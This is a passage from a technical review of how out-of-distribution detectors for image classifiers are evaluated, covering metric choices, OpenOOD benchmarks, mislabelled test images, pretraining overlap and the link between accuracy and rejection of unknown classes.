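Hypothetical detector A scores 20% of unknown images above every known image and the other 80% below them all. Hypothetical detector B scores 90% of known images above every unknown image and the other 10% below them all.

| Detector | AUROC | Unknown images accepted at 95% TPR | Unknown images accepted at 90% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 20% | 20% |
| B | 0.90 | 100% | 0% |

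Detector B has the higher AUROC, but it is useless if 95% of known images must be accepted. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including impractical ones that reject most known images. FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold, where B fails, even though B works perfectly if losing 10% of known images is acceptable.

This kind of disagreement also occurs in practice. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors for reinforcement-learning agents rather than image classifiers, found that AUROC and FPR95 often favoured different detectors on its harder tests. It recommends deciding what matters most in use before choosing one.

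AUROC also does not measure how far apart the scores are. If every known image scored 0.501 and every unknown image 0.500, AUROC would be 1, but the threshold would have to fall in a gap of 0.001. A slight change in the images could then cause many errors. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) objects that the usual metrics take little account of the threshold. It proposes the area under the threshold curve, which penalises detectors whose scores for known and unknown images lie close together.

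None of these metrics checks the labels of accepted images. If the classifier had mislabelled all six known images in the example, AUROC would still be 17/24. Spratling's system with random labels could even get a perfect result. If it gave every known image a score of 0.9 and every unknown image 0.1, and picked among ten labels, its AUROC and AUPR would be 1 and its FPR95 would be 0, yet about 90% of its labels would be wrong. (The open-set classification rate, OSCR, counts an accepted known image only if its label is right.)

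The metrics also penalise a detector for giving low scores to known images that the classifier mislabels. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, tested this on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. When they counted all ImageNet validation images as known, the FPR95 of MSP was 27.54% worse than that of GradNorm, a score computed from the network's gradients. When they counted only the images the classifier got right, MSP was 16.55% better. So part of GradNorm's advantage came from accepting images that the classifier got wrong.

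### A separate threshold or setting for each test set

Evaluators usually test a detector on several sets of unknown images and average the results. If known images are the positives, the FPR95 threshold depends only on them, so it is the same for every set. If unknown images are the positives, each set has its own threshold.

Suppose images 3 and 6 in the example form a near set, and images 8 and 10 a far set. Rejecting both near images takes a threshold above 0.85, which also rejects four of the six known images. Rejecting both far images takes a threshold just above 0.50, which also rejects one known image. The average of these two false positive rates is 42%, but any single threshold that rejects all four unknown images also rejects at least 67% of the known images. A deployed system could achieve the average only by choosing its threshold according to which set an image came from, and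 if it had that information, it would not need a detector.

In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) report FPR95 with unknown images as positives, to match OpenOOD. For use with a fixed threshold, however, they recommend a cut-off that rejects 5% of a separate set of known images. An operator can set this cut-off without any unknown images.

Averaging AUROC over several sets is less of a problem. The near set has an AUROC of 6/12 and the far set has 11/12. Their average is 17/24, which is also the AUROC for all four images together. In general, the average equals the AUROC of a mixture in which each set has the same weight.

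Evaluators can also give a detector an unfair advantage by choosing its settings with the same unknown images that they use for the final test, which makes the results too optimistic. One such setting is how many training images the detector compares a new image with. Zhang and colleagues criticised several earlier papers for this, including the one that introduced ODIN. OpenOOD v1.5 uses separate validation images. For CIFAR-10, these are 1,000 images from 20 classes that do not appear in the test.

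This is fairer, but evaluators still get information that a deployed system would lack. For ImageNet, the unknown validation images come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the test sets. The settings can also differ between benchmarks. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026), for example, searches for each detector's best settings separately on each benchmark, whereas someone running a real system has to choose one group of settings before the unknown images arrive. Gursoy and Mansard come closer to that situation, setting up their own detector with at most 5,000 known images and no unknown ones.

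### Held-out classes and openness

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) points out that when testers hold out some classes of a dataset as unknown, they must make sure the classifier never trained on them, or the score is contaminated.

The result can depend on which classes are held out. Dhifli and Diallo therefore proposed a procedure that repeats the test:

1. Choose P classes at random and set aside all their images.
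2. Divide the images of the remaining classes into equal parts.
3. Train on all parts except one, then test on that part together with the images set aside in step 1.
4. Repeat step 3 until every part has served as test data, then start again with a different choice of P classes.

They also defined openness more simply than Scheirer and colleagues did, as the number of unseen classes divided by the total number of classes. The two definitions give very different openness values for the four held-out-class tests in OpenOOD. The last column shows the AUROC of MSP in the 2022 results.

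| Test | Known classes | Unknown classes | Openness (Scheirer) | Openness (Dhifli and Diallo) | AUROC of MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 6 | 4 | 13% | 40% | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 13% | 40% | 85.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 50 | 18% | 50% | 81.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20 | 180 | 57% | 90% | 73.0 |

Openness is useful for comparing tests on the same dataset, but it is calculated from the number of classes, not what they look like, so it does not measure difficulty. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests are equally open under both definitions, yet their AUROCs differ by 11 points because handwritten digits are much easier to tell apart than photographs of animals and vehicles.

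### The OpenOOD protocol

Held-out-class tests are small, and researchers who used a second dataset for the unknown images each chose their own. Zhang and colleagues compared the test settings of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent pattern. OpenOOD fixes the datasets so that detectors can be compared. Version 1.5 has four main benchmarks, including these two:

| Known classes | Near sets | Far sets |
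|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN (house numbers), Textures, Places365 (scenes) |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist (nature photographs), Textures, OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes in a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-picked images. An evaluator computes AUROC on each set, then averages it separately for the near and far groups. Zhang and colleagues trained each method three times for every benchmark except 1,000-class ImageNet.

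The near and far groups changed between versions. In 2022, the near group for ImageNet included iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, and the far group included MNIST and SVHN. Version 1.5 moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O to the far group. KNN, a detector that measures how far an image's features lie from those of the most similar training images, had a near AUROC of 80.8 in the 2022 version and 71.1 in version 1.5. The two figures come from different images, so the drop does not mean that KNN got worse.

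### What OpenOOD found

Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods and found no single best one. The table gives AUROC for five detectors that work with an already trained classifier. ReAct limits unusually large activations before computing the score. ASH removes most activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
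|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

Of the five methods, ASH is the best on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, while KNN is the best on CIFAR-10 and the worst on ImageNet's near sets. On ImageNet, ASH improves on MSP by 10.5 points on the far sets but by only 2.2 on the near ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be partly because earlier researchers mostly designed their methods with far sets in mind. The best near result on ImageNet, 82.2, came from combining ASH with AugMix, a training method that blends altered copies of each picture.

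However, far sets can be harder to detect than near ones. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, MSP had an AUROC of 80.3 on the near sets and 77.8 on the far sets.

Training on examples of unknown images helped mainly when those examples resembled the test images. Outlier Exposure, which uses such training, had the highest AUROC on the near sets for CIFAR-100 (88.3) after training on images similar to one of those sets. On the far sets it scored 81.4, and several methods without such training scored higher.

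Version 1.5 also has a "full-spectrum" test, in which the detector should accept shifted images of known classes as well, such as paintings and corrupted photographs. On ImageNet, this lowered the near AUROC of MSP from 76.0 to 60.8, and most other detectors also lost more than 10 points. The detectors tend to reject known objects in a new style, even when the classifier could label them correctly.

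### Results from 2026

OpenOOD is still a standard test. For instance, *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) uses its near and far groups to compare four ways of training a classifier. Newer detectors score higher, but the difference between scores on near and far sets remains large on ImageNet.

*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) introduces a detector and tests it on ImageNet with Swin-T, a type of vision transformer. When the threshold is set to reject 95% of the unknown images, the detector also rejects 15.2% of known images if the unknown set is iNaturalist, a far set, and 70.0% if it is SSB-hard, a near set. The corresponding figures for MSP are 37.3% and 80.9%.

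Detectors built on CLIP show a similar pattern. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) presents one that also uses written descriptions of things outside the known classes. With ImageNet as the known classes, its AUROC is 96.7 on Textures but 84.2 on NINCO. With CIFAR-10, it reaches 100.0 on MNIST and 91.8 on CIFAR-100. A far set like MNIST is therefore no longer useful for comparing strong detectors.

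A detector's performance also depends on the network. Gursoy and Mansard tested 16 detectors on four ImageNet networks, averaging the near and far results. SCALE, which rescales a network's activations, had the highest AUROC on ResNet-50, 88.9, but only 67.0 on a vision transformer. CADRef, which compares an image's features with those typical of its predicted class, had the best average over the four networks, 87.1. MSP, the oldest baseline, averaged 82.3, so the improvement after nearly a decade of research is modest.

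There is less sign of progress on the held-out-class tests. On Tiny ImageNet with 20 known classes, the highest AUROC for a detector applied to an already trained classifier was 75.7 in the 2022 OpenOOD results and 74.6 in Gursoy and Mansard's 2026 table. The trained networks may differ, so the lower score doesn't mean that detectors became worse, but the test is still hard for newer ones.

### The best detector depends on the metric

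Gursoy and Mansard's held-out-class results also show that the choice of metric can change which detector ranks first. The table gives averages over the four tests (MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet), with each detector's rank among the 16 in brackets. FPR95 here is the share of known images rejected, so lower is better. PRO searches for a small change to the image that minimises the score, then uses that minimum. GEN is based on the entropy of the class probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread.

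| Detector | Mean FPR95 | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PRO | 48.18 (1st) | 83.94 (8th) |
| KNN | 48.98 (2nd) | 84.85 (1st) |
| TriScore | 49.95 (3rd) | 83.47 (10th) |
| GEN | 50.67 (5th) | 84.69 (2nd) |

PRO has the lowest mean FPR95 because it is close to the lowest on all four tests, although it is not the lowest on any of them. It ranks eighth on AUROC. The differences are small, and a different choice of held-out classes could change the order, so these results are weak evidence that any of the four detectors is better than the others.

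In *Open Horizons*, Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025) found larger disagreements. They trained a classifier on CLIP image features from six CIFAR-10 classes, held out the other four, and treated unknown images as positives. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average, accounting for how the features vary.

| Score | AUROC | AUPR | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
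| MSP | 84.47 | 71.59 | 40.18 |
| Energy | 87.46 | 76.07 | **37.58** |
| Mahalanobis | 87.68 | **80.66** | 51.82 |
| KNN | **87.95** | 79.70 | 38.10 |

A different detector does best on each metric, and the Mahalanobis score is best on AUPR but worst on FPR95. This is probably because AUPR gives more weight to the images that a detector ranks as most clearly unknown, while FPR95 depends on the unknown images that are hardest to detect. The Mahalanobis score seems to identify obvious cases well but give some unknown images almost the same scores as known ones. It might suit someone who wants to find a few new objects in a large collection, but the energy score or KNN would be better for catching nearly every unknown image.

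## Are the test images labelled correctly and truly unseen?

An evaluator counts every accepted image from an "unknown" set as a false positive, which is fair only if none of those images shows a known object. Suppose 100 of 1,000 "unknown" images do. A perfect system correctly accepts these 100 and rejects the other 900, but its reported false positive rate is 100/1,000 = 10% instead of 0%. The 900 correctly labelled images all score below the known test images, but the other 100 score about as high as the known test images, so the system's AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 instead of 1.

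Such mistakes can also rank the worse detector first. Suppose detector A accepts 45 of the 900 truly unknown images and 95 of the 100 that show known objects, while detector B accepts 72 and 50. A is better on both groups, but its reported false positive rate is 14.0%, against 12.2% for B.

### Known objects in "unknown" sets

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the unknown-class sets commonly used with ImageNet classifiers. In some sets, more than half of the images showed a known object, meaning one from an ImageNet class. Sometimes the set's class overlapped with an ImageNet class, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay". Other images happened to include a known object, such as a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures.

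One photograph showed a flying fox, a large bat, with oranges behind it. A vision transformer recognised the oranges confidently enough to accept the image, which counted as an error. A weaker network, ResNet-50, mistook the bat for a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that it rejected the image, which counted as correct.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) measured how much these images affect the FPR95 of a strong classifier, EVA02-L. The table compares its FPR95 on the full sets with that on the inspected images that showed no known object. Known images are the positives, and each FPR95 comes from whichever of 21 detectors did best.

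| Unknown-class set | Images showing a known object | FPR95, full set | FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Across the eleven sets that Rozumnyi and colleagues compared, the average error fell from 22.6% to 12.2%, so nearly half of the reported error came from flaws in the test sets. SSB-hard, one of OpenOOD's two near-OOD sets for ImageNet, therefore seems difficult partly because some of its images are mislabelled.

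A perfect detector would accept about 60% of the Places set, but the best-scoring one accepted only 25.3%. It must have rejected more than half of the images with known objects, and those wrong rejections improved its score. Cleaning also changed which detector came first on seven of the eleven sets, though some of those changes may be due to chance because the cleaned samples have only 151 to 383 images each.

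Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"). They first compared each candidate class with dictionary and biological definitions, and excluded it if it fitted any reading of an ImageNet class name. For example, they excluded the Sumatran orangutan because ImageNet has a class called "orangutan", even though the scientific name attached to that class belongs to the Bornean species. They then checked every image themselves, with a vision transformer's top five predictions on screen to remind them what to look for. They removed an image if an object from an ImageNet class was even partly visible, or if they were unsure. The remaining images cover 64 classes.

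### A new class or a new look?

A test set with no known objects can still be a poor test if its images also differ in style, because a detector that responds only to style could pass it. Wang and colleagues raised this objection to Places and proposed testing the two shifts separately, using SSB for new classes and ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R for changes in appearance. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found many known objects in SSB, among other sets.

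Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a cleaner set of images from new classes. They took the images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the usual 1,000 classes come, so that known and unknown photographs were collected in the same way. They removed every class that contains a known class or belongs to one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also removed all living things, because the category tree handles them inconsistently and, for example, doesn't link "herbivore" to "cattle". They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones, and six more removing mislabelled images. The final set has 31,807 images from 637 classes.

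The table gives AUROC averaged over 13 convolutional networks. OpenImage-O has few known objects but comes from a different source than ImageNet. ViM combines a network's features with its logits, and Max-Cosine uses the angle between an image's features and each class.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 |
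| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 |
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 |

ASH leads MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O and trails it slightly on ImageNet-OOD, where the top six detectors are within 1.2 points of each other. This alone doesn't prove that the earlier gains came from detecting style, because the classes in ImageNet-OOD may be harder to tell from the known ones.

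Other experiments by Yang and colleagues support the explanation more directly. They zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, a known class. The classifier still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence, and the photograph's MSP was higher than that of 95% of the ImageNet-OOD images. But the change in framing lowered its ViM score, which was higher than that of 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images before the zoom and only 62% afterwards.

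They also ran detectors on networks with random, untrained weights. Such a network has no known classes, so a detector should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on any test, and on ImageNet-OOD it did. But the detectors tended to mark blurred ImageNet photographs as unknown and noisy ones as known, so they can respond to how an image looks even when the network has not learned to recognise what it shows.

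### Wrong labels on the known images

The known images in these tests usually come from ImageNet's validation set, which contains labelling errors. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new human labels for this set and found that recent classifiers had improved much less than the original labels suggested. Rozumnyi and colleagues cite an earlier audit that put the error rate at about 6%, while *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) mentions an estimate of about 20%.

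*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., August 2026) provides new labels for all 50,000 images. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes, with suggestions from image models, and drew a box around each known object. At first they tried to mark every object, but some were so small that the result depended on how hard each person looked, so they settled on objects that stand out at first sight.

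According to the new labels, 4,150 images (8.3%) show known objects but not the one named on the original label, and another 1,886 (3.8%) show no known object at all. Volkov and colleagues call the original labels in both groups incorrect, about 12% of the total. A third of all images show objects from more than one class, so a classifier can name an object that is in the image and still be marked wrong.

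Counting any valid label as correct helps some models much more than others. It raises GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.6%, but EVA-02's only from 91.33% to 91.38%. EVA-02 was already fitted to ImageNet's way of labelling, and about five points of its original lead over GPT-5.4 came from ImageNet's original labels.

Volkov and colleagues also estimated the labelling errors in several shifted sets. They used images for which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, two models that tend to make different mistakes, chose the same label. On the original validation set, the shared answer was wrong 4.7% of the time, judged by the corrected labels. On ImageNetV2, the models agreed on 6,801 images, and their answer differed from the given label for 11.2% of them. If the models are equally reliable on both sets, the extra 6.4%, about 436 images, must have wrong labels.

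The same calculation gives 2,861 wrong labels among the 50,889 drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, but the assumption is weaker there because two models may well misread the same drawing. Wrong labels widen a robustness gap only if they are more common in the shifted set than in the clean one.

### Fi-ImageNet-1k: unknown images found among the known ones

The images with no known object are errors in a test of known classes, but they can be used to test how a classifier handles unknown ones. In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues, from the same Prague research group, turned some of them into an unknown-class set. They began with 2,597 validation images that the annotators had not assigned to any class. The annotators had marked 474 of these as showing no ImageNet class and the other 2,123 only as "uncertain", so every image needed another check.

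For each image, the checkers had a description by GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search and the original label. They could also compare the image with the known classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to it, and with classes that annotators often confused with the original one. The check had three stages:

1. Two annotators independently judged whether the image was unknown, known or ambiguous. For an unknown image, they also had to name the object.
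2. If they agreed, their verdict was final.
3. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them. The image counted as ambiguous unless all three reached agreement.

They confirmed 655 images as unknown, found a known object in 962 and left 980 as ambiguous. Of the 474 images that trained annotators had marked as showing no ImageNet class, 197 did show one, so a single round of checking is not enough, even when it is careful.

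The 655 images cover 522 different things. Just over half are closely related to the original label, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel or a concert tuba labelled as a French horn. Others have little to do with it, such as a cloudy sky labelled as wool.

The next table gives the best results for EVA02-L from the same 21 detectors.

| Unknown-class set | Images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
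| Cleaned samples of eleven older sets | 2,715 | 12.2% | 97.4 |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% | 96.7 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% | 96.2 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% | 84.2 |

None of the 30 classifiers trained on ImageNet did much better. The lowest FPR95 was 64.4%, for a classifier built on the seven-billion-parameter network DINOv3. The small number of images doesn't explain the difference, because the standard error for a rate of 65% is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 655), or 1.9 percentage points. But the set is too small to say which of a network's two best detectors is better, since they usually differ by less than three points.

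These images are also unusually easy to mistake, because the people who checked ImageNet's labels had already accepted a wrong label for each one. A rate of 65% on such look-alikes is therefore a poor guide to how often a classifier would accept an ordinary unknown object. The training images may contain the same kind of mistake. If some tayras there are labelled "weasel", the classifier learned to call them weasels, and the tayra is not really an unseen class.

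Because its known and unknown images come from the same source, Fi-ImageNet-1k can also be used to test the 2023 finding that newer detectors hardly improve on MSP. The finding roughly holds for ResNet-50, where AUROC is 71.8 with MSP and 74.2 with the best detector. For EVA02-L, however, a recent variant of the Mahalanobis score raises AUROC from 74.4 to 84.2, so the finding doesn't hold for every large pretrained network.

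Vision-language models can also compare an image with names of things outside the known classes, so Rozumnyi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 list 20 look-alikes for each known class. Adding these names lowered the FPR95 of SigLIP2-g from 71.8% to 51.3%, although GPT-5.4 had also helped the annotators name the images, which may favour its list. With the 522 correct names, FPR95 was 6.0%. The model can tell a tayra from a weasel when given the name "tayra", but nobody can list every unknown object in advance.

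### What "unseen" means after pretraining

Many developers now start from a backbone, a network trained on a larger collection of images, and adapt it to the known classes. The larger collection may include classes the tester treats as unknown. For example, EVA02-L learned the classes of ImageNet-21K before its final training on the 1,000 known classes, and the test images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) notes the same overlap for the best vision transformers and ConvNeXt networks in its tests.

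This overlap probably explains only part of their success. On ImageNet-OOD, the best FPR95 is 64.1% for ResNet-50, which was trained only on the 1,000 classes, and 18.8% for EVA02-L. On NINCO the improvement is almost as large, from 59.4% to 16.9%, even though more than half of NINCO's classes come from a collection of species chosen because they are not in ImageNet-21K. In seven comparisons of similar networks on Fi-ImageNet-1k, pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowered FPR95 by an average of 4.7 points.

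Exposure can also make detection worse. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, took backbones pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a final layer to recognise the CIFAR-100 classes. They used new photographs from 30 ImageNet classes as familiar unknowns and low-resolution scenes from the LSUN dataset as unfamiliar ones. The table gives the AUROC of MSP for three small vision transformers.

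| Pretraining method | Unfamiliar unknowns (LSUN) | Familiar unknowns (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| With class labels | 73.9 | 89.5 |
| iBOT, without labels | 79.7 | 55.5 |
| DINO, without labels | 78.2 | 56.6 |

Miyai and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the backbones arrange images. Training with labels pulls each class into a tight cluster, so images of an unknown class tend to stay clear of the regions that the final layer assigns to known classes. Training without labels leaves each class more scattered, and some unknown images land inside those regions. They found a similar weakness in CLIP. To fix this, they compare an image's backbone features directly with those of known images, ignoring the final layer's class boundaries.

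Some researchers have instead changed the definition of an unknown image. For detectors built on CLIP, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) calls an image unknown if it belongs to none of the classes the user names, whatever CLIP saw in pretraining. This definition is workable, but a test based on it measures whether a system rejects images outside the user's list, not how well it handles new kinds of image. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) raises the same problem for shifted images, which a model may also have seen in pretraining. It notes that training every model from scratch would solve this but would take a lot of compute.

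A narrower problem, and one that is easier to detect, is that the images used to set up the detector sometimes include a supposedly unknown class. *Decodable but Not Detectable* proposes a check that needs no retraining of the backbone. The evaluator fits a linear classifier to the network's features, using the true known/unknown labels. If the classifier separates the two groups almost perfectly, yet the best ordinary detector has an AUROC below 0.65, the class has probably leaked into the setup images. Of 20 test settings, only the one with a confirmed leak showed this pattern in every run.

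Another approach is to photograph things that are unlikely to be in any training set. For *TerraIncognita*, Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues (2025) collected 237 images of 100 rare insect species, mostly from light traps in Central and South America, and added 200 images of 100 better-known species. They planned to replace about a quarter of the images every three months for at least a year. Models had to name each insect's order, family, genus and species, or answer "Unknown" where uncertain.

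The twelve models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, correctly declined to name a species for 55% to 88% of the rare insects. Claude 3 Opus was among the best at 88%, but it didn't name a species for any of the better-known insects either. GPT-4.1 named a species for 61% of the better-known insects, but declined for only 55% of the rare ones. The species names the models gave were almost always wrong, so many of the insects that the benchmark treats as known were in practice unknown to the models.

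## Do classifiers that label known classes better also reject unknown classes better?

If classifiers that label known classes better always rejected unknown classes better too, evaluators could measure accuracy on clean images and skip the tests on unknown classes. Researchers would also have little need for special open-set methods, because ordinary progress in image classification would improve rejection. But better labeling could also come with worse rejection, because a network that fits its training classes very closely might learn only what separates them from one another and assign every new object to one of them.

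### The case for a link

*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared accuracy on known classes with AUROC for detecting unknown ones. They trained a small convolutional network on the standard held-out-class tests, using ordinary training and two versions of ARPL, a method that learns a "reciprocal point" for each class to represent everything outside that class. Across methods and datasets, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95.

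That figure pools datasets ranging from handwritten digits to Tiny ImageNet. Digits are easier than photographs to label and to distinguish from unknown classes, so the correlation could be high even if better training did not improve rejection. The ImageNet experiments avoid this problem because every network is tested on the same images. Vaze and colleagues tested published networks from several families on two sets of 1,000 unknown classes, SSB-easy and SSB-hard. In ImageNet's category tree, the SSB-hard classes are closer to the known classes.

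| Networks compared | Correlation, SSB-easy | Correlation, SSB-hard |
|---|---|---|
| All families | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNets only | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Within the ResNet family, the more accurate network was almost always better at rejecting unknown classes. A vision transformer departed from the general trend, but its pretraining images included the unknown classes, which gave it an advantage. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that both test sets also contain many known objects. Recognising these objects lowers a network's AUROC, which may have weakened the correlations.

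Vaze and colleagues also retrained their small network to test whether raising accuracy improves rejection, since a correlation alone does not show this. They trained it for longer, altered the training images in more ways, and used label smoothing, which changes the training targets. The table gives AUROC on two of the six tests. OpenHybrid estimates how common an image's features are among the training images.

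| Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, earlier published result | 67.7 | 57.7 |
| MSP, better training | 90.1 | 82.7 |
| Maximum logit, better training | 93.6 | 83.0 |
| ARPL with artificial unknowns, earlier published result | 91.0 | 78.2 |
| ARPL with artificial unknowns, better training | 93.9 | 82.5 |
| OpenHybrid, earlier published result | 95.0 | 79.3 |

When both methods used the better training, ARPL and the maximum logit differed by only 0.03 points on average over the six tests. Much of the apparent advantage of specialized methods came from comparing them with a poorly trained baseline. The effect of better training is better evidence than the correlations for a link between labeling known classes and rejecting unknown ones, because accuracy and AUROC both rose while the network and the data stayed the same.

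### Testing the methods of two research fields together

Hongjun Wang and colleagues, including Vaze and Han, later made a wider comparison. They ran methods designed for held-out classes and methods designed for unknown images from a second dataset on both kinds of test. Methods that did well on one kind usually did well on the other. The table gives results for ResNet-18 with the maximum logit as the score. The accuracy figures are for the networks used in the second-dataset tests, which were trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

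| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, second-dataset tests | AUROC, held-out-class tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 94.4 | 90.3 |
| ARPL with artificial unknowns | 91.0% | 95.1 | 92.3 |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.2% | 98.6 | 93.6 |

Ordinary training gave the highest accuracy here but the lowest AUROC. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy and detection rose together on small datasets but moved in opposite directions on large ones. Each trend is based on only four training methods, so neither is strong evidence.

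Their large benchmark combines the ImageNet sets from SSB with unknown bird species, car models and aircraft variants. Outlier Exposure went from best to worst on this benchmark. Ordinary training had an average AUROC of 84.1 on the unknown classes. Outlier Exposure averaged 80.8 when its examples of unknown images were pictures of scenes, and 71.1 when they were varied web photographs. As in the OpenOOD results, the method helped mainly when its examples resembled the unknown test images, which is hard to arrange for a test this broad.

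### Recipes that raise accuracy but not rejection

The link can also fail for particular pairs of classifier and score. In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Averly and Chao applied five scores to several ImageNet networks, with a threshold that accepted 95% of the clean images each network labelled correctly. More accurate networks generally accepted fewer images of unknown classes, but with GradNorm as the score, they accepted more. The other exception was a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe from TorchVision, a standard software library, that includes longer training, stronger image alterations and label smoothing. The recipe made the network more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 on both clean and shifted images, but worse at rejecting unknown classes.

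Averly and Chao did not determine which part of the recipe was responsible. One possible cause in recipes of this kind is Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, so that a mixture of 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". When Wang and colleagues added Mixup to ordinary training on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose slightly, from 95.5% to 95.8%, but the average AUROC of the maximum logit on the second-dataset tests fell from 94.4 to 86.6. They attribute the drop to Mixup teaching the network to divide its confidence between two classes. This lowers the largest logits, and an unusually large logit normally marks an image as known.

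With Mixup, AUROC on the held-out-class tests rose slightly, from 90.3 to 90.7. The same change in training can therefore improve detection of one kind of unknown image and worsen detection of another.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 versions of one network, ResNet-50, to separate the effect of training from that of network design. All were trained on ImageNet, but with different methods. The researchers ran 21 detectors on eight sets of unknown images and used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings, to measure the link between labelling known classes well and rejecting unknown ones.

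| Networks included | Correlation between accuracy and AUROC |
|---|---|
| Up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 (76.2%) | 0.38 |
| At or above that accuracy | −0.08 |
| All 56 | 0.04 |

Most networks in the lower range were trained to resist attacks, and this training reduces their accuracy. Above the baseline, the correlation is so close to zero that it is better read as no useful link than as a reversed one. The correlation also hides large differences between detectors. As accuracy rose beyond the baseline, AUROC fell clearly for ReAct and SCALE but hardly at all for GEN.

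Krumpl and colleagues trace the decline to Mixup, to CutMix (which pastes part of one picture into another) and to the newer TorchVision recipe. These methods narrow the range of the network's features and make the largest logits more alike, so the scores of known and unknown images overlap more. The decline is largest for detectors that rely on the size of logits or activations.

These results are compatible with those of Vaze and colleagues, whose retraining started from a baseline with an AUROC of 57.7 on Tiny ImageNet, where learning the classes properly could help a lot. Their ResNets also differed in size, while Krumpl and colleagues kept the size fixed and varied the training recipe. Moving to a larger network of the same family may well improve both classification and rejection, but a developer who gains two points of accuracy from a new recipe has to test rejection separately.

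### Label smoothing

Ordinary training gives a photograph of a cat a target of 1 for "cat" and 0 for every other class. Many developers use label smoothing instead because it often raises accuracy. It lowers the target for the right class to 1 − α + α/K and raises the target for each of the other classes to α/K, where K is the number of classes and α sets the amount of smoothing. With four classes and α = 0.2, the targets are 0.85 for "cat" and 0.05 for each of the others.

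In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, changing only the smoothing strength α. Smoothing slightly reduced errors when the networks rejected few images or none. But it made MSP worse at detecting the networks' mistakes, and the effect grew with α. To keep errors to 1% of accepted labels, the smoothed networks had to reject almost every image.

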